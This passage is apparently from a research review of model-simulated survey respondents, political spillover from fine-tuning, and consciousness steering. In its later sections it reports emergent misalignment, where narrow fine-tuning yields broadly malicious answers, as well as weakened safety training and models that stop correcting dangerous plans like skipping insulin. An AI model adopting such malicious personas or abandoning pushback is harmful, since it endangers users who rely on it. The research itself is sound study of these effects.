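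The human correlations ranged from −0.65 to 0.76, while GPT-4o's clustered near −1 and 1. Much of this apparent exaggeration comes from the method. People who give the same answer to one statement give different answers to the next, and this scatter keeps human correlations well below 1. GPT-4o made only one prediction for each of the five answers, so its predictions had no such scatter. If it predicted 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4 as the first answer went from 1 to 5, the correlation would be 0.87, even though the prediction moved by only one point. Ma and Powell list the small number of outputs as a limitation, and say that repeated sampling and asking for probabilities added little variation. Their study is good evidence that GPT-4o can predict which opinions go together, but weak evidence that it overestimates how strongly they do.

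A second test avoids this problem by using real people's answers. Given a person's responses to the eight statements most similar to a target statement, GPT-4o predicted their exact answer to the target 45.2% of the time. Given responses to eight dissimilar statements, chosen because they correlated with the target, it was right 41.9% of the time. Chance was 29.4%. Statistical models trained on the human data reached 49.6% and 45.5%, respectively.

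Similar wording biased GPT-4o somewhat. When people's answers to two statements were less strongly linked than the wording suggested, GPT-4o ranked the link too high 65% of the time. The four questions in this report are all about AI, so a model might link them partly because they share a subject.

### Three models and three surveys

Bang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of exaggeration. They used three American surveys with between 622 and 1,284 respondents and kept half of the data for testing. For each respondent in that half, they gave a model the person's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology, and asked it to answer as that person. They then compared the simulated public with the real one.

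In every combination of model and survey tested, the models' answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were more closely linked than people's answers, with correlations 1.6 to 4.6 times as large. Party identification also explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as in people's. Only one of the surveys was given to all three models. It had 14 questions on climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes.

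| Statistic, as a multiple of the human value | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between unrelated issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Spread of answers within each party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Share of variation that party explains | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |

When Bang and colleagues compared two separate groups of real people in the same way, the ratios stayed between 0.98 and 1.20, so chance can't explain these results.

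GPT-6.1-Sol, the only commercial model of the three, had the most extreme score on every measure. But it answered all 14 questions in one call, whereas the other two models answered each question separately and still exaggerated. A model that can see its earlier answers may give later answers that are consistent with them. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) reports that showing a model its earlier answers changed how its answers related to each other, bringing them closer to the human pattern than training on single questions did. Nobody has run GPT-6.1-Sol with separate calls on this survey, so we don't know how much of the 4.65 comes from the model and how much from the format.

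Party should be useful to a simulator that has only six facts about a person, but a good simulator would also reproduce the Democrats who dislike taxes and the Republicans who worry about the climate. Correcting the averages doesn't restore this variety. After Bang and colleagues adjusted each question so that each answer had the right overall share, unrelated opinions were still 1.54 times as correlated in Qwen's answers as in people's, and 2.43 times as correlated in Gemma's.

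### Why adding randomness only appears to help

Researchers have tried to make simulated people more varied by raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, by telling models to avoid stereotypes, and by giving each persona a life story. These methods lower the correlations, but on Qwen they did so mainly by making each persona less consistent with itself.

Suppose two opinions correlate at 0.2 among people and at 0.4 among personas that always give the same answer when asked again. If we add randomness to the personas' answers until only half of the variation in each answer is stable, their correlation falls to 0.2, matching the figure for people. The match is misleading because the correlation would return to 0.4 if we asked each persona the questions many times and averaged its answers.

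On Qwen, the test-retest reliability of these personas was only 33–59% of the human level. Real respondents switched sides on an issue in 8.1% of cases over ten days, while the personas switched in 15–18% of cases between two runs. A researcher using the personas to track opinion would therefore have recorded many shifts that never happened.

Bang and colleagues then made each persona favour its most likely answers until it was about as consistent as a person. They measured error as the overall difference between the simulated and human correlations. Across the survey's 91 pairs of questions, the typical error per pair was about 0.15 to 0.20 for the inconsistent personas and rose to between 0.23 and 0.27 once they answered consistently. The typical difference between two groups of real people was 0.12.

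Only some language models have low reliability. GPT-6.1-Sol's personas were at least as consistent as people. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models with a personality questionnaire that contained the same item twice. People gave the same answer both times in about 73% of cases. Qwen did so in 54% and Gemma in 99%, and seven of the nine models were more consistent than people. Chidichimo and colleagues report many faults in the models, although they work for a company that sells simulated surveys and so have a reason to play such faults down.

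They also found a more direct sign of false packages. Answers from DeepSeek, Grok, Mistral and Qwen correlated about as strongly across different subjects as within the same subject. In a US Census Bureau survey, the correlation between people's answers was about 0.20 higher for questions about the same subject than for questions about different subjects. For the four models, that difference was between −0.09 and 0.07.

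### Stable exceptions to the party line

As a remedy, Bang and colleagues propose giving each persona lasting opinions of its own. Besides the six facts, each persona gets a level of interest in politics, a set of priorities among six values (such as tradition and security), and a position on each issue relative to its party. For example, one strong Democrat is "noticeably more conservative" on taxes than most people who share his politics, but noticeably more liberal on regulating banks.

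The program draws these traits at random. Following Converse, it gives more exceptions to personas who pay little attention to politics and none to those who follow it closely. The researchers then sharpen each persona's answers to make them consistent and adjust the totals to match published results for each party. The personas don't use any real person's answers to the survey questions.

On Qwen, this reduced the correlation between unrelated issues from 1.73 to 1.10 times the human level, with reliability at 95% of the human level. On Gemma, the correlation was 1.30 times the human level. When Bang and colleagues compared methods at 90% of human reliability, their method had the lowest error in all six combinations of the two open models and three surveys, although its lead in one of them was small enough to be due to chance.

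On Qwen, the full method's typical error per pair of questions was 0.18, compared with 0.26 for equally sharpened personas with no added details. When Bang and colleagues replaced the new traits with irrelevant details about hobbies and daily routines, the error was about 0.22, so a longer description explains only part of the gain.

The simulated public is still inaccurate. The typical error per pair of questions on Qwen was about 0.18, closer to the human figure of 0.12 but still above it. The personas also overreacted to slanted news. A slanted story moved real people's opinions on its topic by 0.10 standard deviations, but moved Qwen's standard personas by 0.64 and the improved ones by 0.39 to 0.48.

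The remedy reduced GPT-6.1-Sol's error when the researchers matched only the overall totals, but it did worse than a simple instruction to avoid party stereotypes when they matched the totals for each party. The model applied each exception to every question on an issue, so a persona that was a little conservative on climate became conservative on every climate question.

Telling a model that a persona departs from its party on some issues also had almost no effect on issues that the description left out. In one test, the researchers stated exceptions on climate, financial regulation and infrastructure but didn't mention veterans' care or taxes. The personas' opinions on those two issues were still linked to their other opinions 1.53 times as strongly as in people, compared with 1.55 times for the standard personas.

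Much of the independence between issues with this remedy comes from the researchers, who use a random number generator to choose the exceptions. The results show that a model can play someone with an unusual mix of views when told what the mix is, but the model's own associations between views seem not to have changed.

### Philosophers and world values

Models also exaggerate links between people's characteristics and their views outside party politics. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* (2026), Shi and Haupt had seven models play 277 real philosophers, based on each one's education, specialities and interests. The strongest correlation between a personal characteristic and a philosophical position was 0.57 among the real philosophers and 0.29 in a larger survey of 1,785 people. In the models' answers, the strongest correlation ranged from 0.66 to 0.93, depending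 on the model.

The 0.93 came from GPT-5.1, which linked specialising in the philosophy of biology with holding the "biological view" of personal identity. The large survey found no significant link between the two. GPT-5.1 may well have linked them because of the shared word, much as similar wording misled GPT-4o. Other strong links were real. GPT-5.1 linked specialising in the philosophy of religion with belief in God at 0.88, and in the large survey 78% of those specialists believe in God, 61 percentage points more than other philosophers.

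This study is the closest to questions about AI, because its 100 questions include ones on consciousness and whether people could survive mind uploading. Among the philosophers GPT-4o simulated, the main dimension of disagreement mostly reflected answers on dualism, physicalism and mind uploading, whereas among real philosophers it spanned logic, metaphysics and the mind.

The comparison of dimensions is weak, however. The real philosophers answered only 19% of the questions on average. If they had picked questions independently, about ten people would have answered both questions in a typical pair, too few for a useful correlation. The comparison with the survey of 1,785 people is much stronger.

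Models can also get the human pattern wrong without exaggerating it. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared a small model, Phi-3 Mini, with the World Values Survey. The model played ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives, and the study checked which average answers rose and fell together across the groups. The model's match with the human pattern was only 0.158, while two random halves of the human data matched almost perfectly. A version trained on Reddit posts by members of each group came closer to the groups' actual answers, but its match with the pattern was even lower, at 0.09. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) also reports that models can agree with people on average while linking the answers differently, and suggests overgeneralisation as a possible cause.

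Party also influenced how some older models handled a task unrelated to politics. In *Mind the (Belief) Gap* (2025), Borah, Houalla and Mihalcea had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 play partisans who needed help recognising meaningless patterns in sentences. At least 70% of the time, the models chose advice from a source that shared their politics over a source that was better at the task. People made the same mistake in a similar experiment, so the models seem to be copying human behaviour more than exaggerating it. The experiment also measured trust in sources rather than beliefs.

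### Would this carry over to questions about AI?

None of the surveys that Bang and colleagues used asks about AI. Based on the polls, party differences alone would produce a correlation of about 0.06 between concern about AI's environmental impact and the belief that AI is developing too fast. If Bang and colleagues' results carried over to these questions, party would explain 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in both opinions among simulated respondents, and the correlation would rise to an estimated 0.15 to 0.47.

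Models may not exaggerate party lines on AI as they do on other issues. Americans have argued about taxes and climate along party lines for decades, and models have trained on much of that argument. The party gap on AI and extinction only opened in the last three years, so a model may have no clear party line to exaggerate. It might also pick the wrong line. A model playing a strong Democrat could follow the polls and express worry about extinction, or follow left-wing critics such as Bender and Hanna and dismiss the risk.

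Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, argue that a match between simulated and real people in one setting can't rule out systematic errors in another. Likewise, errors about party politics are a good reason to test for similar errors about AI, but we can't use them to estimate how large those would be.

Playing a partisan is also a different task from answering as an assistant. Telling a model to answer as a strong Democrat encourages it to produce a typical one. Someone who asks ChatGPT about extinction gives no such instruction, and post-training may have taught the model a separate default answer to each question. Williams and colleagues cite an earlier finding that most models favour particular policies but aren't consistent enough across topics to have a political worldview. The exaggeration that Bang and colleagues found could therefore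 be large in simulated surveys and absent from ordinary conversations. It could still appear in them if a model infers a user's politics from a remark about data centres and adjusts its other answers to match.

### Finding where a package comes from

To find where a package comes from, researchers would need to measure how strongly the same opinions are linked in the training text, the base model (before post-training) and the finished model. Suppose two opinions about AI correlate at 0.1 among the public and at 0.4 in the finished model. The table shows three simple possibilities, using invented correlations.

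| Training text | Base model | Finished model | Likely source of the exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | The people who write about AI |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Learning to predict text |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | Post-training |

For the first column, researchers would look for writers who express a view on both questions and score each view separately. For the second, they could give the base model the opening of an essay that takes a position on one question, sample many continuations, and score what it writes about the other question. The finished model should do the same task, then answer the questions both as a persona and as an assistant. If the link between the views appeared only in the persona's answers, the instruction to play a part would be the likely cause. The scores need to be similarly reliable in all the comparisons, because noise makes a model's views look less linked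 than they are.

The base model is the hardest to test, because developers often don't release it. Bang and colleagues wanted base models for one of their comparisons, but none was available for the models they studied. The finished models were a poor substitute because they described themselves as an AI when asked to "Tell me about yourself".

Post-training is a plausible cause. In the earlier comparison, three models gave mixed political answers before post-training and answers about as one-sided as those of strong partisans after it. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) reports that post-training, and further training on survey answers, removed differences between countries. On one question, GPT-4o and a model trained on survey data gave answers that did not vary across 12 countries, although people's answers varied substantially. But less variety doesn't mean a stronger correlation,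 since answers that never vary can't correlate with anything.

Shi and Haupt found that a model's correlations can become more human-like while its answers become less varied. They trained Llama 3.1 8B further on real philosophers' answers, which brought the overall spread of its correlations closer to the human one and lowered the strongest link between a speciality and a position from 0.79 to 0.71. But the model now gave the same answer for all 277 philosophers on 15 questions.

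Even a clear result in the table would leave other explanations open, because a base model differs from its training text in many ways. A more decisive experiment would train two small models on the same text, except that in one model's copy no author would express both opinions. If only the other model linked the opinions, the link must have come from training on authors who expressed both.

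## How training on one topic shifts answers on others

Companies often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a small set of examples, so that it writes in their style or knows their field. Researchers can also use fine-tuning to change what a model has learned about one topic and see how its answers on others change, which they can't do with correlations alone. Any resulting change on the other topics is *spillover*. The most relevant experiments so far concern politics, and they suggest that examples as mild as a preference for country music can cause spillover.

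### Two hundred answers about economics

For *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) wrote 200 technical questions about economics and had Claude Opus 4 answer each from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced point of view. When asked about the best tax base, for example, Claude favoured taxing consumption in its right-leaning answer, because high taxes on capital discourage investment, and taxing capital income and wealth in its left-leaning answer, because the richest people have so much of both. The answers are dry, academic and defensible, and none mentions a party or a politician. All three sets passed OpenAI's screening of training data. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set.

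They used two measures. *Breadth* is the range of untrained topics on which the model's answers shift. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 (strongly right-leaning) to 1 (strongly left-leaning), and for each topic

shift = average score after fine-tuning − average score before

*Amplification* is how much further fine-tuning moves the model than a prompt does. The researchers put five of the training examples into a prompt for the original GPT-4.1 and told it to continue with the same style and values on all topics. Then

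amplification = shift from fine-tuning − shift from prompting

GPT-4.1 might already associate free-market economics with conservative views on crime. If so, a few examples would be enough to bring out that association.

Training on the right-leaning answers moved GPT-4.1's answers on topics other than economics by −0.186 on average, and training on the left-leaning answers moved them by +0.168. (Elsewhere the paper gives 0.20 in each direction, averaged over ten political categories.) Answers in all ten categories moved in the expected direction, including those on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. Even answers about food and drink moved, by −0.11 and +0.14. Answers to neutral questions about hobbies and games, which served as a control, moved by only −0.02 and +0.05.

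Part of this shift might be reasonable. Someone who becomes convinced that regulation usually backfires has some reason to doubt environmental regulation too. But the economics of taxation has very little bearing on taste in art or food, so reasonable inference can't explain the whole shift.

Fine-tuning amplified the effect of right-leaning answers more than that of left-leaning ones. Averaged over the ten categories, fine-tuning on left-leaning answers moved GPT-4.1 only about 0.04 further than five examples in a prompt did. For right-leaning answers, the difference was about 0.19, because the prompt barely moved the model. On criminal justice, the right-leaning prompt moved it 0.11 to the left, while fine-tuning moved it 0.31 to the right. Graham and colleagues recommend prompting as an easy way to preview the direction in which fine-tuning will push a model. On these figures, the preview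 works well for left-leaning economics and badly for right-leaning economics. GPT-4.1's original answers already lean slightly left, and a prompt may be too weak to overcome that.

Training on the balanced answers also moved the model about 0.05 to the right. Data that seems neutral can still shift a model that didn't start in the middle.

### Music, office policy and food safety

The music experiments are harder to dismiss than the economics results, which a sceptic could attribute to economics already being a political subject. Graham and colleagues wrote 100 short questions such as "Do you prefer country music or hip-hop?" and fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4.1 on answers in favour of country and another on answers in favour of pop, indie and hip-hop. They trained a third copy on about 150 answers in the voice of an imaginary snob who thinks good taste requires studying classical music.

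| Category | Right-leaning economics | Left-leaning economics | Country music | Pop and hip-hop | Classical snob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.30 | +0.20 | −0.04 |
| Environment | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.31 | +0.13 | +0.08 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.18 | +0.14 | −0.01 |
| Personal relationships | −0.19 | +0.15 | −0.25 | +0.12 | −0.19 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.20 | +0.11 | −0.08 |

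Training on answers that favored country music moved the model about as far on criminal justice and the environment as training on right-leaning economics answers did. Liking country music is no evidence about sentencing policy or pollution, so these shifts fit the definition of a package much better than the economics results do.

The main exception is the classical snob model, which moved right on personal relationships, left on the environment, and hardly at all on several other topics. Graham and colleagues suggest that a snobbish music professor doesn't clearly belong to either political side.

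Fine-tuning on data that a company might use also shifted the model's answers. Training on 50 pieces of workplace advice, which tended to explain individual complaints as systemic problems, moved the model left by 0.152, or about 90% of the shift from left-leaning economics. Training on answers to 62 practical finance questions, such as whether to issue bonds or borrow from a bank, produced a shift of −0.135 when the answers leaned right and +0.131 when they leaned left. A company that fine-tunes a model only for finance could therefore also change its answers about crime.

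The food-safety experiment used a different scale, from 0 for a rigorously scientific style to 1 for the credulous style of wellness culture. One dataset had correct facts but the tone of a glossy wellness magazine. Training on it raised the model's score by 0.48 on health and 0.38 on history and archaeology. But the score also rose by 0.27 on the neutral questions about hobbies and games, so much of the change was probably just a new tone that the model used for everything.

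In a separate test, users described dangerous delusions or plans, such as skipping insulin. The original GPT-4.1 scored 0.74 for pushing back, where 1 is a firm correction. The model trained on accurate facts in a wellness tone scored 0.58, and one trained on false claims about food scored 0.10. The false-claims model also lost 16 percentage points on a test of school mathematics, which suggests broader damage. All the other fine-tuned models stayed within one point of the original on the mathematics test.

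### Checks without a model as judge

In the main experiments, GPT-4.1 scored the answers of its own fine-tuned copies. Judges from other model families gave almost the same pattern of shifts, and their estimates correlated with GPT-4.1's at 0.98 to 0.99. All the judges could still share a bias, so Graham and colleagues also ran tests that need no judge.

One test had 159 questions, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. The original GPT-4.1 chose the left-leaning answer 70% of the time, compared with 42% after training on right-leaning economics, 59% after balanced training and 86% after left-leaning training. Each figure averages the results from both answer orders. When the right-leaning answer always came first, the right-trained model's shift to the right was 38 percentage points instead of 27, because fine-tuning had also made the model more likely to choose the first answer.

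Results were less clear on questionnaires written by humans. On 1,506 questions from American opinion surveys, the researchers subtracted each model's similarity to Republicans from its similarity to Democrats. The difference was 0.047 for the original model, 0.008 after training on right-leaning economics and 0.072 after training on left-leaning economics. Both changes were in the expected direction but small. On the economic scale of the Political Compass, where negative scores are left-wing, the original model scored −8.38. Training on right-leaning economics moved it to −4.00, but training on balanced economics moved it further right, to −3.50. The right-leaning content therefore doesn't seem to have caused the shift on this test.

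The same problem appears in a smaller replication with Google's Gemma-3 12B. Training on left-leaning economics moved the model by +0.09, right-leaning economics by −0.04, and the balanced answers by −0.06. The leftward shift replicates at about half its original size. The rightward shift is doubtful because the balanced answers moved the model slightly further right.

Models wrote nearly all of the training data, which could have caused the spillover. To check, Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on questions and answers from think tank websites. Material from the Tax Foundation, the Heritage Foundation and the Cato Institute moved the model by −0.07, and material from two progressive think tanks moved it by +0.11. This data was openly political and covered several topics, so the result shows only that human-written answers can cause spillover too.

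### Diluting the lesson

A simple way to reduce these shifts is to mix the training examples with ordinary ones. Graham and colleagues combined each set of 200 economics answers with 200 answers that the original GPT-4.1 had written to everyday and coding requests. The average shift from training on left-leaning economics answers shrank from +0.20 to +0.10, though all ten categories still moved significantly. The shift from right-leaning economics answers shrank from −0.20 to −0.02 and remained significant only for the environment and for science and technology.

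Graham and colleagues think the effect of the right-leaning training faded more because it went against GPT-4.1's original lean. The ordinary examples may have strengthened that lean, since GPT-4.1 wrote them.

Dilution may also weaken the lesson that the developer wanted to teach. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, studied this trade-off using models that learned to give unsafe or flattering advice. They trained five models in many different ways and compared how often each gave bad advice on the trained subject and on other subjects. For any pair of subjects, such as medicine and home repairs, the two rates fell close to a single line when plotted on a suitable scale, even though the models came from different families. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or a standard penalty on large adjustments mostly moved a model along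 this line. When these changes reduced bad advice on other subjects, it was mostly because the model had also learned to give less of it on the trained subject.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and Mukherjee and colleagues had more success when they trained only three of them at a time. After training on unsafe medical advice, the line for home repairs had a slope of 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. A model could therefore learn the unsafe medical advice well and still give less unsafe advice about home repairs. But flattery spread to other subjects almost completely whichever layers they trained. They didn't test data mixing or political opinions, so it's still unknown whether mixing moves a model along the line or lowers the line.

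### Neurons shared between topics

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked inside the model for the cause of spillover. They used four small models from the Llama and Qwen families and a dataset of about 6,000 political questions on crime, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science. Each question has a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. For each topic, they fine-tuned one copy of a model to lean left and another to lean right.

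Both copies then read the same text while the researchers recorded the activity of their neurons. A neuron here is a small unit in the network that produces a number, its activation, for each token. The researchers gave each neuron a score:

*S* = √{ Σ [*a*(right) − *a*(left)]² / *T* }

Here *a*(right) and *a*(left) are the neuron's activations in the two copies at the same token, and *T* is the number of tokens. The score is the typical size of the difference between these activations. Squaring keeps positive and negative differences from cancelling. If a neuron's activations differ by 3 at one token and by −1 at another, its score is √[(9 + 1)/2], or about 2.2.

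Zhang and colleagues selected the highest-scoring neurons for each of six topics. They called a neuron *general* if it was selected for all six and *topic-specific* otherwise. General neurons made up about 4.35% of all neurons and topic-specific ones about 0.65%, so nearly nine-tenths of the selected neurons were general. That proportion is more informative than the 5% total, which mostly reflects the researchers' choice of cut-off.

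Even that overlap may have nothing to do with politics. The score doesn't adjust for how active a neuron usually is, so neurons with large activations could score highly on every topic. The label "topic-specific" is also loose, because the paper's formula applies it even to neurons that matter for five of the six topics.

The patching test gives better evidence that these neurons affect political answers. While the original model answered a question, the researchers replaced only the selected neurons' activations with those from the right-leaning copy. Patching the general neurons moved the model's answers to the right on all the topics, while patching the topic-specific neurons moved answers a lot on their own topic and only a little on the others. However, the researchers prompted the models to take a side, and GPT-4o-mini labeled each answer as left- or right-leaning, with no neutral option.

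If spillover happens through general neurons, preventing them from changing during training should reduce it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by freezing the general neurons and fine-tuning the rest of the model on right-leaning answers. They measured spillover as the typical change in stance on the five untrained topics, on a scale from −1 to 1. For Llama-3.1-8B, spillover fell from about 0.63 with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.42, while the model still learned the intended stance on the trained topic. Freezing randomly chosen neurons didn't help.

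The paper reports an average reduction in spillover of 20% across the four models. For three of them, this figure matches a fall of about 0.20 on the scale. The average reductions in the paper's tables are between 33% and 40% of the spillover from ordinary fine-tuning.

Most of the spillover remained, so the general neurons can't be its only route. Freezing more neurons didn't stop it either. When Llama-3.1-8B learned right-leaning answers about crime, the spillover was 0.85 with ordinary fine-tuning, 0.43 with neurons frozen at the 5% cut-off and 0.70 at a 25% cut-off. Zhang and colleagues say that a looser cut-off separates the two kinds of neuron less precisely. But it also freezes every neuron that the stricter one does, so it should block at least as much spillover. Perhaps a model that can't adjust its most useful neurons learns the new answers through other neurons, in a way that affects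 other topics more.

### Preferences for sports teams

In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-32B on questions about the model's favourite sports team, each answered with only a team's name. One copy was trained on 99 answers naming teams from the American South, and another on 98 answers naming teams from coastal states. Terry predicted that the Southern model would become more conservative and the coastal model more liberal.

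Fine-tuning changed the models' political answers, but not in the predicted way. When asked to rate its support for something from 0 to 9, the original model gave almost the same rating every time. Both fine-tuned models gave a much wider range of ratings. For example, both often rated their support for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, at 0, while the original model rated it 5. The two fine-tuned models gave similar answers on most of the nine questions. Both gave higher support ratings to the right to bear arms, a conservative position, and to abortion, a liberal one.

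When Terry asked the models to explain their more extreme ratings, some explanations contradicted the rating, and some were gibberish. The coastal model's explanation for its maximum rating of support for abortion was "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". The Southern model sometimes responded that it had meant to give a different number.

Terry offers two possible reasons for the changes. The models may have learned to express opinions, which the original model normally denied having, or they may have become less coherent and started producing noise. A third copy trained on a random mixture of teams would have helped test both ideas. The contrast between the datasets may also have been weak, because several Southern states are coastal.

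### Which explanation fits?

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for spillover. The model may infer what sort of person would give the answers in the training data, then answer everything as that person. It may represent the topics with shared internal features, so that changing its stance on one changes its stance on the others. Or fine-tuning may weaken the effects of its earlier training, whatever the new examples contain.

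Graham and colleagues' results can separate general disturbance from the other two. Their left- and right-leaning models learned from the same questions, with answers in the same academic style, so any effect of fine-tuning that doesn't depend on the answers' politics should be the same in both. The average of the two models' changes estimates this shared effect, and half the difference between them estimates the effect of the political content.

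| Measure | Change after right-leaning economics | Change after left-leaning economics | Common effect | Effect of content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political lean, GPT-4.1 | −0.186 | +0.168 | −0.01 | 0.18 |
| Political lean, Gemma-3 | −0.04 | +0.09 | +0.02 | 0.06 |
| Extreme answers to right-wing prompts, GPT-4.1 | +0.19 | +0.08 | +0.14 | 0.06 |
| Extreme answers to left-wing prompts, GPT-4.1 | +0.20 | +0.26 | +0.23 | 0.03 |

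The change in GPT-4.1's political lean comes almost entirely from the content of the training data, so general disturbance from training can't explain it. The same isn't true of the last two rows, which come from prompts designed to draw out extreme views, such as race science on the right and political violence on the left. Training on either right-leaning or left-leaning economics made GPT-4.1 more willing to express both kinds, and even balanced answers raised the two scores by 0.19 and 0.11. These extreme answers are the most alarming results in the paper, but they seem to come mainly from weakened safety training, so they provide little evidence about whether the model treats separate questions as one package.

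Terry's results show the opposite pattern to the first row. The two sports models changed a lot, but mostly in the same way, which is what disturbance would produce. A researcher who had trained only the Southern model might have noticed that its answers now favored gun rights and concluded that training had made them conservative.

The other two explanations are harder to tell apart, because a model that infers a persona must represent it somewhere, possibly in shared neurons. The best evidence for personas comes from *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), most of the malice disappears if the training data presents the same insecure code as material for a security course, which changes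 the likely motives of the code's author.

Experiments on the models' internal features support this reading. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found a "toxic persona" feature that strongly controls the malicious answers. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to undo the damage. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that fine-tuning on four unrelated kinds of bad data activated the same small set of features, which existed before the fine-tuning. Blocking these features throughout training cut the rate of broadly malicious answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

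This blocking experiment dealt with malice, which is not an ideology, and nobody has run it on political opinions. The classical snob is the most useful case for those opinions. If fine-tuning had adjusted a single left–right feature, the snob's answers should have moved in the same political direction on every topic. Instead they moved in different directions, which better fits a professor with some conservative and some liberal opinions, but most of the shifts are small.

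Graham and colleagues also asked the models 160 questions about physical directions, such as whether to turn left or right at a fork. The original GPT-4.1 chose options such as right, clockwise and starboard 47% of the time, compared with 54% for the model trained on right-leaning economics and 42% for the one trained on left-leaning economics. This is hard to explain with a persona, because free-market economists aren't known to prefer those directions. More likely, training strengthened something the model associates with the word "right", which would be a rather shallow shared feature.

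It is also unclear where in the model spillover arises. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the neurons they identified as political were in the top layers, but Mukherjee and colleagues found that unsafe advice spread least when they trained only those layers. These results don't contradict each other, because the studies covered different behaviours, but they make it less likely that a single mechanism explains all spillover.

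*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning can both shift the assistant towards a darker character and damage the model's ability to play distinct characters. A model with this damage might give confused answers like those of the sports models, while one that had only changed character should remain coherent.

Spillover can be useful. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned a very small Llama model to match the spread of Americans' answers to survey questions. Training on one topic improved the match on nearly all the others, by an amount that depended on how closely the topics were related. The model may have learned something about public opinion, or just how people tend to use survey scales, and it could have learned either without favoring one political side.

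### From politics to AI

None of the three main studies trained a model on questions about AI. Graham and colleagues came closest when they tried their prompting method on another team's examples of a model claiming to be conscious. Their American survey questions also include some about automation, on which the models trained on left- and right-leaning economics both scored 0.01. On questions about guns, they scored 0.21 and −0.03 respectively. This is weak evidence that opinions about technology are less tied to a political side. The score depends on how much Democrats and Republicans differ, so it can't move far on questions where the parties mostly agree.

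The form in which a model is trained on an opinion may also matter. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced the features behind emergent misalignment to web pages about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably make models malicious, but fine-tuning on questions and answers with the same content did. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) adds that what a model learns in a role close to its usual one tends to generalize more widely. If the same holds for opinions about AI, training on thousands of essays by AI critics would affect a model's answers less than training on a few hundred examples in which the assistant itself talks like a critic.

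Suppose a company fine-tunes a customer-service model on accurate but worried answers about data centres' water use. The model's estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI should fall if it learns to answer like a professional AI critic, and rise if it learns to answer like a typical liberal voter. If fine-tuning only disturbs the model, the estimate should change by about the same amount after training on equally accurate but reassuring answers. Different models could also learn to answer like different people from the same examples, and an average across models might then show no change even though every model's estimate had shifted.

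## What moves with a model's claims about consciousness

The closest known experiment on any of the four questions is about sentience. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) made three small models claim to be conscious and recorded how their other answers changed. The new answers attributed more mind to chatbots, but also to animals, cars and mountains, and expressed more belief in vampires.

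### Three versions of each model

The models were Meta's Llama-3-8B and Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, all from 2024 and far weaker than today's leading systems. The researchers tested each one in its ordinary form, then with its tendency to refuse harmful requests removed, and then while steering it, which means changing its internal activity as it runs.

To work out how to steer, Kim and colleagues ran 2,472 short texts through each model. Some affirmed that the speaker was conscious and others denied it. At any layer, a model's activity is a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. The direction from the average point for denials to the average point for affirmations is the "consciousness vector", *v*. While the model answered questions, the researchers added some of this vector at one layer:

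new activity = old activity + *c* × *v*

They chose the strength, *c*, partly by checking that it raised the model's ratings of its own consciousness by 2 to 7 points out of 10. Those ratings therefore rose by design, and the findings are the changes in the model's other answers.

Each model rated, from 0 to 10, the extent to which various things have minds, intentions, emotions or free will. It answered every question 100 times. A sample of 500 Americans had answered most of the same questions in 2023.

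| Mind attributed to | Ordinary models | Refusals removed | Steered models | Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 | not asked |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Technology, such as cars and televisions | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
| Natural objects, such as mountains | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 | not asked |

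All the ratings changed significantly except those for humans. Belief in 13 supernatural or disputed things, including ghosts and astrology, rose from 1.20 to 1.63 to 2.11 on a scale from 0 to 3. Under steering, belief in vampires, witches and werewolves rose the most, by about 1.25 points each, which took the average answer from "probably does not exist" to "probably does exist".

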